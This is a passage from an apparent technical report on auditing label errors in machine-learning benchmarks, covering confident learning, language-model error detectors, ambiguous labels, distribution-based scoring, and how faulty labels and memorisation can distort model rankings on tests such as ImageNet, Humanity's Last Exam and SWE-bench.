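The model must not have trained on the items it judges, since it might have memorised their labels. It gives each item a probability for every class. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the model gives the class on items with that label. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for "letter" and 0.8 for "memo". If the model gives a page labelled "letter" a probability of 0.85 for "memo", the page exceeds the threshold for memos but not the one for letters, so the method counts it as a memo with the wrong label. Adding up these cases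 and adjusting for the size of each class gives an estimated error rate for the whole test.

Separate thresholds for each class help when a model is generally less confident about one class than another, but not when it has learned a labelling mistake from its training data. For example, RVL-CDIP often labels memos as "letter", so a model trained on it will assign a high probability to the same wrong label in the test set.

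### Confident learning on RVL-CDIP

Larson and Leach could measure how many label errors the method misses because their team had reviewed every page. Reviewers had found 4,719 of the 40,000 test labels (11.8%) to be wrong or had been unsure about them, and Larson and Leach counted all of these as errors. The probabilities came from eleven models trained on the original labels.

Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of the pages. Of these flags, 39.7% to 57.1% were correct, and they caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the lowest estimate and found the fewest errors, as one would expect if better models learn the labelling mistakes more thoroughly. A cruder rule, which flags every page where the model's answer differs from the label, found more of the wrong labels (23.5%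 to 38.4%).

Northcutt and colleagues' estimates count only errors that people confirmed among the flagged items. On RVL-CDIP, the same procedure would have produced an error rate of 1.2% to 2.7%, between a tenth and a quarter of the true figure. The share of correct flags would not have revealed this underestimate, because it was about half in both studies. Errors in their ten datasets may be more scattered than RVL-CDIP's and therefore easier to detect, but nobody has reviewed all of those datasets to find out.

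The flags can also mislead an auditor about where the errors are. Reviewers rejected or doubted 30.7% of the labels on letters and 6.3% of those on presentations, but confident learning flagged 5.6% of the letters and 9.0% of the presentations, which made presentations look worse than letters.

The method does save time in finding some errors. For each model, Larson and Leach took the 4,719 pages with the most doubtful labels. Between 34.5% and 40.0% of these labels were wrong, about three times the rate in a random selection. When a flagged page had a better category, the model predicted it 67% to 89% of the time.

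### Other detectors based on trained models

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many detectors of this kind on image and tabular data with artificial and real errors. No method was best in every case. The most consistent one averages the model's probabilities over all of training, then compares the average for the stored label with the highest average among the other labels. It relies on models' tendency to learn clear patterns early and memorise odd labels later.

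Pickler and colleagues let every detector flag as many items as there are wrong labels. This makes the comparison fair, but an auditor without a reference doesn't know that number, and so can't tell where in the ranking to stop, even if the detector ranks items well.

Rare classes cause another problem because models tend to be underconfident about them, so a detector may give a label a low trust score merely because it is unusual. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an artificial dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the items. Each class had five wrong labels, but an ordinary detector gave its lowest trust scores to items from the rare class, most of which had the right label. In a moderation test where harmful comments are rare, such a detector would direct reviewers to harmful comments that are already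 labelled correctly.

Chibane and colleagues' remedy is to calibrate the model first, adjusting its probabilities so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This improved detection across a collection of 19 text and tabular datasets. However, they judged detectors by how well a new model performed after training on the filtered data, which is a different goal from counting errors in a test set. The main experiments also used a separate set of correctly labeled items for calibration, so they too needed a small reference.

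### Language models as error detectors

A general language model that hasn't trained on a benchmark's labels has had less opportunity to learn the mistakes in them. Larson and Leach ran four language models to see how well they classify documents, but their results also allow a test of this. Each model received the text of each page and the names of the 16 categories, without examples. Llama 4 Maverick matched 67.6% of the original labels on the 38,377 test pages with readable text, and 73.5% on the 33,796 of these whose labels the reviewers had accepted. It therefore matched about 25,900 labels, including about 24,800 accepted ones. The remaining matches cover only about 1,100 of the 4,581 faulty labels, and the model contradicted the other 3,500 or so.

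Each contradiction counts as a flag in the table, which also shows the results of the same calculation for the other language models. The table includes the two trained models that found the smallest and largest shares of errors with confident learning.

| Detector | Faulty labels flagged | Accepted labels flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 with confident learning | 11% | 1% | 57% |
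| VGG-16 with confident learning | 23% | 4% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76% | 26% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 75% | 33% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 38% | 21% |

The language models flag about three quarters of the faulty labels, but they also flag many correct ones, because they are much worse at the task than the trained models. Llama flags 32% of all pages, and reviewing only those would find 76% of the errors. On pages where reviewers had assigned a new category, Llama chose that category about half the time, roughly three times as often as LayoutLMv3, which had learned from the original labels. All four language models are open models from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

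Audits that used stronger models have also found real errors. Physicians checked some of the MedCalc-Bench labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed and rejected most of them, and reviewers of the two sets of summaries usually agreed with the models. In these audits, the models could check each label against the patient's notes or the source text. An automatic checker upheld most of the disputed labels on the cybersecurity questions, but those questions depended more on what the models already knew.

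Guo's two judges show that results can vary widely even for one kind of task. On random ImageNet images, they caught nearly half of the wrong labels, and about two thirds of their rejections would be correct at ReImageNet's error rate. On ImageNet-A, they missed almost all of the known errors. An auditor without a reference would have seen few flags there and could have concluded that the labels were good.

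## Items with no single right label

Comparison with a reference, latent class analysis and confident learning all assume that each item has one true label (premise 5). ImageNet's photographs of several objects are an easy exception, because an answer key can list every object. The problem is harder when the possible labels exclude each other and careful people still choose different ones.

An item may have no single right label because it lacks the evidence needed to decide the answer, because the categories are vague or too fine to apply consistently, or because the question asks for a judgement. An auditor who only compares labels with a reference will count every disagreement on these items as an error.

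### Missing evidence

In May 2023, floods hit Emilia-Romagna in Italy, and the Copernicus Emergency Management Service mapped the water from satellite images. Clouds hid part of the region, and the annotators did not mark the ground beneath them as flooded. Each of those places was either flooded or dry, so it has a true label, but the images don't show which label is true.

Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, used this map to evaluate a model that predicts flooding from data such as rainfall and terrain. According to the map, 52% of the area that the model predicted as flooded was flooded, and many of the apparent errors lay under cloud. When they instead scored whole tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, counting a tile as flooded if water covered at least 2.5% of it, the figure rose to 80%. However, a model can put the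 water in the wrong half of a tile and still be scored as correct, so the rise doesn't show how many of the original errors came from the labels.

Benchmark items can also leave out the fact needed to choose between labels. One test of word meanings includes a news report in which a scientist "says" something, and the test's list of meanings separates expressing something in words from uttering it aloud. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that an expert who reviewed the item found it "Unclear if reported speech or quote from something written".

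A reference can settle such cases if it uses evidence from outside the item. A radar image, which shows water through cloud, could correct the flood map, and the reporter's notes could show whether the scientist spoke. The corrected map would make a fairer test, because the flood model doesn't rely on a view of the ground. But a language model given only the news report would still have to guess, so adding the missing information or dropping the item would be better.

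### Where scrub becomes forest

The official land-cover map of the United States assigns one of 16 classes to each 30-metre square. A square counts as forest if woody plants at least 5 metres tall cover 20% or more of it, and as shrubland if the plants are shorter. Young trees grow past 5 metres without any visible change in the landscape, and an interpreter can't measure their height from an aerial photograph. *Classification and mapping of low-statured 'shrubland' cover types in post-agricultural landscapes* (2022) identified shrubland in the US Northeast from images and found that two national maps classified most of it as tree cover or wetland. Some of these disagreements may be errors, and others may be borderline cases.

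Wickham, Stehman and colleagues (2023) allowed for borderline cases when they checked the national map in *Thematic accuracy assessment of the NLCD 2019 land cover*. An experienced interpreter labelled 3,245 sample squares without seeing the map's labels, and could give a square an alternate label as well as a primary one. The interpreter gave 43% of the squares an alternate, in some cases because the square had mixed land cover or its position was uncertain. The map's estimated accuracy was 77.5% against the primary labels alone and 87.1% if either label counted as correct. With the 16 classes merged into eight, these figures were 83.1% and 90.3%.

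The scoring rule also affects whether the map seems to have improved. For land cover in 2016, the new edition scored about 5 percentage points higher than the previous one against the primary labels. When alternates counted too, the new edition scored 87.1% and the previous one 86.9%. The previous edition's assessment had alternates for 63% of its squares, so part of the 5 points may come from how interpreters chose between primary and alternate labels.

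Training does not remove this kind of disagreement. *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (Hechinger, Zhu and Kauermann, 2023) examines 159,581 satellite image tiles that 11 trained experts had sorted into 17 types of surface. All 11 agreed on 77% of the tiles. On one tile from Berlin, seven voted for low plants and four for sparsely built land.

To estimate how often experts confuse the types, Hechinger and colleagues assumed that each tile has one true type, as latent class analysis does. For London, they estimated that experts looking at scrub would choose "scrub" half the time and "scattered trees" the other half. The figure is imprecise because scrub received few votes. It also depends on the assumption of one true type, since the model would count half of the votes as mistakes even if both descriptions fitted the land equally well.

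### The lexEN study of word meanings

Dictionaries make similar distinctions between meanings. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* presents lexEN, a corrected version of a standard test. In each of the test's 4,917 items, a model reads a sentence and picks the meaning of one word from a list in WordNet. Researchers had already corrected the test's labels in 2022.

The lexEN team ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 on the items and flagged an item for people to check if its label conflicted with the outputs of at least six variants. This flagged 363 items, and a threshold of five would have added 59.

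Three professional lexicographers then independently reviewed each flagged item with the surrounding text and the full list of meanings, and either chose the best meaning or marked the item as unanswerable. They couldn't see each other's choices or the stored label, but the screen highlighted meanings that an earlier annotation or the models had marked as plausible, without identifying the source. The team warned them in the instructions that a highlight was not a hint, but did not measure whether the highlights influenced their choices.

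The team fixed the decision rule in advance. If at least two of the three reviewers chose the same meaning, that meaning became the label. The team removed the item if at least two reviewers found it unanswerable or if no two agreed.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Kept, all three reviewers chose the same meaning | 124 |
| Kept, two of the three chose the same meaning | 183 |
| Removed, at least two found the item unanswerable | 27 |
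| Removed, no two reviewers agreed | 29 |
| Total | 363 |

The team kept 307 items, relabeling 211 and keeping the old label for 96. It removed the other 56, which left 4,861 items in the test.

Some of the new labels correct plain mistakes. In a sentence about companies bidding for "auctioned fields", the existing label defined a field as land cleared of trees, but all three reviewers chose land with something valuable underneath, such as oil. Other items had no correct option. One sentence expressed a wish that political leaders were "mute", but the only available meaning was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness.

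The 211 changes don't give an error rate for the whole test, because nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items. Labels could change only where GPT-5.5 had disputed them, so any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shares with the original annotators remain. As a partial check, the team used five other model families. All five disputed the label on only 16 of the unreviewed items, but they may also share the annotators' mistakes.

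### Merging the finer meanings

All three lexicographers gave the same answer on only 35.5% of the 363 flagged items. Pairs of lexicographers agreed 54% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more raters by correcting this average for chance agreement, was 0.537. It was close to the raw average because each word has its own list of meanings, which kept chance agreement below 2%.

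Many of the splits were between meanings that barely differ. For example, one report on a court ruling mentions "no evidence". Two reviewers chose the everyday meaning of "evidence", a basis for belief, and one chose the legal meaning, and both readings are defensible.

The team regraded the same answers with a coarser list that merges related meanings. Unanimous agreement rose to 63.1% and Fleiss' kappa to 0.740. On the 307 retained items, the average accuracy of three leading models rose from 66% to 87%.

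Merging can never lower accuracy, so some of this gain was guaranteed. To measure how much, the team merged the meanings at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. Random merging raised kappa by 0.09 and accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, while the real list raised kappa by 0.20 and accuracy by 19 to 22 points. So almost half of the gain would have come from any coarser list. The rest came from merging the particular meanings that people and models confuse.

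The coarse list comes from the team's own company, Glite, which is building a dictionary for language learners. Three public lists gave smaller gains, with kappas of 0.575 to 0.683 and average accuracies of 78% to 81%.

Merging also changed how the models compared with the experts. With the fine meanings, the average kappa on the retained items was 0.600 between pairs of reviewers and 0.549 between a reviewer and a model. With Glite's coarse meanings, the figures were 0.805 and 0.812, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

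A mapping agency can settle vague boundaries by setting a rule, such as the 5-metre minimum tree height for forest, and a laser survey of tree heights could then determine the labels for most map squares. A dictionary publisher can merge two meanings of a word. Such rules make labels consistent, but they are conventions, and another authority may use different categories. Checking against a reference can also reveal labels that are wrong under any definition, such as "farmland" for an oil field.

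An auditor can distinguish these from borderline cases by reporting disagreement under both the fine and the coarse categories. In lexEN, the new labels raised GPT-5.5's score on the whole test by 3.8 points with the fine meanings but only 1.3 points with the coarse ones. About two thirds of the gain came from distinctions that the coarse list ignores.

### Questions of judgement

OpenStreetMap largely avoids questions of judgement. Under the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Verifiability* page, another mapper should be able to visit the same place and collect the same data. The wiki's *Good practice* page therefore excludes opinions such as personal ratings. A volunteer can record a restaurant's name and cuisine but not whether the food is good, so studies that compare OpenStreetMap with official maps rarely encounter differences of opinion.

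Many benchmark labels are opinions, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better. Two people can understand a comment equally well and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between annotators, including those that come from ambiguous items, but not errors such as slips of attention.

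Errors may account for only a minority of the disagreement between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of judgements about chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error.

Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish errors from real disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 500 sentence pairs for which four annotators explained each label they gave. The annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If the group accepts explanations for two different labels, the item probably has more than one reasonable answer.

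### One label or the whole distribution

Researchers disagree about what to do with the variation that remains. The lexEN team adjudicated to a single label because, in its view, an audited benchmark needs a label that its makers can defend. All models are then scored against the same answer key, and anyone can compare their scores.

The single label does not show how close the decision was. Of lexEN's 307 reviewed labels, 183 (60%) had the support of only two of the three lexicographers. A model that gives the third lexicographer's answer gets no credit, the same as a model that picks an absurd one. Removing the 56 items without a clear answer also makes the test less representative of the language, although the team published every reviewer's choices so that others can still use them.

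Plank recommends keeping the distribution of answers, because majority voting gives a comment that ten out of ten people find offensive the same label as one that only six out of ten do. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird, but asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels and not to rely only on accuracy against a single answer.

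Some datasets combine the two approaches. *LandCoverNet* (2020), a set of labelled satellite images, stores one class for each pixel along with a probability calculated from three annotators' votes and their past accuracy.

### Scoring a model against a distribution

A model has to give a probability for each label to be scored against a distribution. Suppose six out of ten people call a comment offensive, so the distribution is 0.6 for "offensive" and 0.4 for "not offensive". The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and these shares. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 at worst.

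| Model | Offensive | Not offensive | Scored against the majority label | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | Right | 0.6 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right | 0.1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.3 |

For model A, the calculation is |0.90 − 0.60| + |0.10 − 0.40| = 0.6. Model C is closer to the human answers than model A is, although it gets no point when only the majority label counts.

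Ratings on a scale need a different measure because some wrong answers are closer than others. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition that included rating sarcasm from 1 to 6. In one example, four people rated the reply "hi" to "hi!" as 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that puts all its probability on 4 has a Manhattan distance of 2 from these ratings, and so does one that puts it all on 6. The competition therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each share of the probability by the number of steps it has to move to match the ratings, then adds the results. This distance is 2.25 for the prediction of 4 and 4.25 for the prediction of 6.

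Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, a standard measure in machine learning, but the organisers dropped it because it can be counterintuitive. For example, a model that matches the human distribution exactly scores 0 if everyone agrees, but 0.67 for the comment with the six-to-four split.

Keeping the distribution has drawbacks too. If one of five annotators misreads a comment, the mistake becomes 20% of that comment's label. Small groups also give unreliable shares. Suppose 60% of a population would find a comment offensive, and a model predicts exactly that. If five randomly chosen people rate the comment, the model's average Manhattan distance from their ratings is 0.33, solely because of sampling chance. With 100 people it is 0.08. The sarcasm dataset has only four to six outside ratings per reply.

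No authority can settle whether a comment is offensive, but a survey can measure how many people in a defined group find it offensive, and an auditor could compare a benchmark's label distribution with that result. The survey would have to sample the population the benchmark is meant to represent, since another group may answer differently. Alternatively, the benchmark could ask whether the comment breaks a particular written policy. Experts could then check the labels against the policy, but the benchmark would no longer measure what people find offensive.

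## How accurate labels must be to compare models

The sixth premise is that the agreement figure shows whether the labels are good enough for their use. For maps, that depends on what the map is used for. Around Heidelberg, OSM was good enough for checking a mapped field but not for adding up the region's farmland, because more than half of it was missing from the map. With a street map that has 90% of its shops in the right category, most people would still find the right shop.

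People mostly use a benchmark to find out which of two models is better, rather than to look up single items. Leading models often differ by only a percentage point or two. Accuracy of 95% would be very good for a map, but in a benchmark, the 5% of labels that are wrong may outnumber the items that separate the two models.

### Two models and 10% wrong labels

Suppose a test has two possible labels per item, and a share e of its labels is wrong. A model with true accuracy a gets a point when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong, since with two labels there is only one way to be wrong. If the errors are independent:

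observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With 10% wrong labels, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.8, or 86.0%, and one that is right 93% of the time scores 84.4%. The better model still scores higher, but both scores are about 9 points too low, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6 because the formula multiplies every difference by 1 − 2e.

A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If each model answers its own random sample of n items, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n, where p₁ and p₂ are their scores. The usual significance test requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. The table shows how many items that takes.

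| | All labels right | 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better model's score | 95.0% | 86.0% |
| Other model's score | 93.0% | 84.4% |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Items per model, separate samples | 1,080 | 3,780 |
| Items, both models on the same sample | 1,080 | 1,690 |

When each model is tested on a separate sample, the wrong labels multiply the number of items needed by 3.5. Most of that increase occurs because a score near 85% varies more from sample to sample than one near 95%.

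Benchmarks normally give every model the same items, so wrong labels do much less harm. When two models give the same answer, they score the same whatever the label is, and the item doesn't affect the gap between them. If the models' errors are independent, the better model alone is right on 6.65% of items and the other alone on 4.65%. Wrong labels shift some of these points to the wrong model but don't create new items on which the models differ, so the number of items needed rises only by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.56.

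Label errors shrink the gap between models most when there are only two possible labels. With four options and random label errors, a wrong answer matches a wrong label just a third of the time, so the gap shrinks only to 1.73 points.

### When wrong labels reverse the order

All of this assumes independent errors. As the RVL-CDIP and ImageNet results showed, a model can learn a benchmark's mistakes, and one model may learn more of them than another.

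In this example, 100 of 1,000 items with two possible labels are mislabelled. Model A is right on 950 items and model B on 930. The last column shows the result if B has learned some of the labelling mistakes but its true accuracy stays the same.

| | Model A | Model B, independent errors | Model B, 30 mistakes learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on which the model is right | 950 | 930 | 930 |
| Points lost because the label is wrong | 95 | 93 | 70 |
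| Points gained by giving the wrong label | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| Score out of 1,000 | 860 | 844 | 890 |

Model B now leads by three points, although it makes 20 more mistakes than model A. Collecting more items of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain.

If r is the share of the wrong labels that a model repeats, its observed accuracy on items with two labels is a + e(2r − 1). The worse model therefore overtakes the better one when its r is higher by more than

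true gap / 2e

The next table gives this threshold in percentage points for several cases.

| Share of wrong labels | True gap 5 points | True gap 2 points | True gap 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | cannot reverse | cannot reverse | 25 |
| 3.3% | 76 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |

Models can differ by 30 points or more in how often they repeat faulty labels. The scores that Larson and Leach published imply that LayoutLMv3 repeated about 77% of RVL-CDIP's faulty labels, while Llama 4 Maverick, which had not trained on them, repeated about 24%. Models trained in similar ways on similar data probably differ much less. Land and Bikel, whose detector uses many models' answers to estimate which items are faulty, found that some models agree with wrong labels unusually often.

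One mislabelled item can at most take a point from the better model and give one to the other, so wrong labels can change the gap between two models by no more than twice the label error rate, or 2e. Apart from sampling chance, an observed lead of more than 2e must be real. At Northcutt and colleagues' average error rate of 3.3%, the lead would have to exceed 6.6 points. This limit holds for any pattern of errors and any number of labels, and it needs no assumption about independence, but few models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard are that far apart.

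It also needs a value for e, on which auditors may disagree. In the audit of HH-RLHF's test pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* reports that when two other models reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. A safe lead on this test is about 4.5 points if the count of 191 is right and about 0.9 points if the count of 38 is right, before allowing for errors among the pairs that nobody reviewed.

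### Noisy test labels since 2003

In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) asked how many cheaply labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item when estimating a classifier's accuracy. Assuming a known mislabelling rate and independent errors, they found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic rates. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the classifier's error rate when the errors are not independent.

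With two possible labels and 10% of them wrong, the formula above implies that one clean item is as informative as about 1.9 noisy ones if the classifier is right 80% of the time, 4 if it is right 95% of the time, and 15 if it is right 99% of the time. Labels that are adequate for evaluating a weak classifier are therefore poor for evaluating a good one.

Cormack and Kołcz write in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from user feedback or third-party reviewers contained more errors than the best spam filters made. If a filter misclassifies 1% of messages, 3% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, then about three quarters of the filter's apparent mistakes are label errors.

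Northcutt and colleagues tested whether real label errors change the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. Removing the errors they had found from the full validation set left the ranking largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images for which reviewers had agreed on a better label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models learn the systematic errors in the labels more thoroughly.

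Part of that reversal may come from how they chose the images. The algorithm flagged images where ResNet-50's predictions contradicted the label. It could therefore catch a labelling mistake that NASNet had learned and ResNet-50 had not, but it would probably miss one that ResNet-50 had learned. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to 2nd. The lexEN corrections may have a similar bias, since a panel of GPT-5.5 variants flagged the items for review. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that GPT-5.5 gained 190 of the 211 relabelled items and lost 5.

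Northcutt and colleagues tested how common label errors would have to be to change the overall ranking of models. They removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones in the test, and scored the models against the corrected labels throughout. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when images with a clear better label had risen from 2.9% to 9% of the test.

In a separate review of ImageNet, experts examined flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found some fault in 16% of the unflagged images, usually a second valid class, and a clearly better label for 3.2%. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by size gives an estimated error rate of about 5% for the whole validation set. That is above the 2.9% but below the 9% at which these two models swap ranks, assuming each model behaves the same way on flagged and unflagged errors.

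Gema and colleagues re-annotated part of the exam benchmark MMLU to create MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of questions are faulty and found that the faults can change model rankings in the worst-affected subjects.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because leading models already scored above 90% on tests such as MMLU. Its 2,500 questions are hard to check because they come from specialists in many fields.

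FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. After their own checks, the benchmark's makers put the error rate at 18%.

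*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba, is the fullest audit so far. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the stored one. In-house reviewers then decided whether each question could stay unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and the in-house reviewers chose between them or combined them.

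| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 26.7% |
| Revised and then accepted | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

The reviewers held back any question with a serious ambiguity, and a question could be marked uncertain because nobody on the team had the expertise to settle it. The stored answers to many of those questions may well be right, so the 73% is not an error rate.

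Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose text or answer had been wrong. If 7 to 10 is the range across the eight models, the revision changed the gap between any two of them by at most 3 points. Models further apart than that kept their order, even though their original scores were several points too low. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the models' answers were used to help identify the faulty questions.

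### Coding tests that reject working code

In SWE-bench Verified, the label for each task is a set of tests that the developers of an open-source project wrote for their own repair of a fault. A model receives a description of the fault, changes the code, and gets the point if the changed code passes the tests. OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

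OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests require details that the task description never mentions. One imports a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair fails if it gives the function another name. Other tests check for additional repairs that the description leaves out.

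The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so they are unlikely to contain many tests that reject good code, but they could contain tests that accept bad code.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. But models can pass a faulty task if they have memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required an unmentioned setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included when the software had introduced that setting. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

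Memorisation can reverse a ranking because, on a faulty task, a model that has memorised the repair gets a point that an equally good model that has not memorised it would miss. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six months of progress. OpenAI did not publish how many of these tasks its rivals or its own earlier models had solved, so nobody can tell how much of that progress came from memorisation.

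OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

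The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, or at least 105 of the 249 on the engineers' list. Models can therefore often pass broken tasks. Some of these tasks have weak tests that accept an incomplete repair, and in others a model may guess or remember the hidden requirement. Both coding audits report the share of broken tasks, but neither gives a corrected ranking, so the effect on the order of the models is unknown.

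### Small corrections to rankings

Other audits do compare rankings before and after correction. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines tests in which a model gives short answers to questions about images. A language model reviewed the answers that the official program had marked wrong for four open models, and accepted many of them.

| Test | Average rise in score | Smallest gap between neighbours | Change in order |
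|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 9.2 points | 1.4 points | None |
| TextVQA | 4.9 points | 0.3 points | Two neighbours swapped |
| DocVQA | 2.4 points | 0.5 points | Two neighbours swapped |

Corrections to the models' scores can change their order only if some scores rise more than others, so the study slightly overstates the danger when it warns that the corrections are larger than the smallest gaps between models. On ST-VQA, the corrections ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 points. That 3.3-point difference could have closed the smallest gap, but it did not.

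Removing faulty items takes less work than correcting them. *Jais 3* used three language models to review 15 Arabic benchmark sets and dropped the 5.3% of items that all three rejected. One of these items gave the number of NATO members as 15, when the alliance has 32. Requiring all three models to agree makes it less likely that a sound question is removed, but an item with a wrong answer stays in the test if even one model makes the same mistake as the answer key.

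### Tests built from the questions that models fail

Some errors in Humanity's Last Exam also come from how its items were selected. When models do too well on a test, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. A correct answer is scored as wrong when the label is wrong, so this selection raises the share of mislabeled items.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation images, using ReImageNet to identify wrong labels. Overall, 11.1% of the images had a wrong label. The share was 28% among the quarter of images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the study misclassified.

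Three quantities determine the result:

share of wrong labels after selection = π × c / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels before selection, f is the share of all items that survive selection, and c is the share of mislabelled items that survive. About 21% of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones, so a mislabelled image was about 13 times as likely to end up in the "hard" set.

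Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models could name, which is the kind of picture a benchmark builder wants.

The error rate rose steadily as the selection became stricter. Each time the number of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of 1.34 if the builder added more models, or 1.49 if the same model had to fail on more views of each image. A curve fitted to these results predicted the error rate for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on new images from ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way, where it predicted an error rate of 46% for the strictest selection but the measured rate was 67%.

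The SWE-bench Verified audit fits the same pattern, since 59.4% of the tasks that o3 failed were faulty. So does a set of image questions with ten human answers each. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. The official answer was disputed, though not necessarily wrong, for 19% of all questions and 66% of those that six models all failed.

### Hard tests without the extra errors

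Choosing test items that models get wrong doesn't always fill a test with label errors. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. One person labelled 200 of them for Guo without seeing the stored labels, could decide on 140, and rejected the stored label for 10% of those, which is no more than ImageNet's own 11.1%. But the other 60 photographs were unclear, so the error rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 stored labels are right, to 37%, if all 60 are wrong.

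For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear photographs of a single object from the images that models had failed on, which probably removed many faulty labels. The models were also limited to 200 of the 1,000 classes. When Guo repeated this part of the selection on ImageNet's validation images, 24.1% of the remaining images had wrong labels, far below the 60.4% that the curve predicted. AdVQA, a set of questions chosen because they fooled models, also had fewer disputed answers than an ordinary set (10.5% against 19.2%), after questions that annotators judged invalid had been removed.

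Even a badly mislabelled test may rank models reasonably well. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that one model misclassified in 324 crops. About half of the pictures come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct answer in the key. Guo rescored 103 models on this half, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in each picture and leaving out pictures with no ImageNet class.

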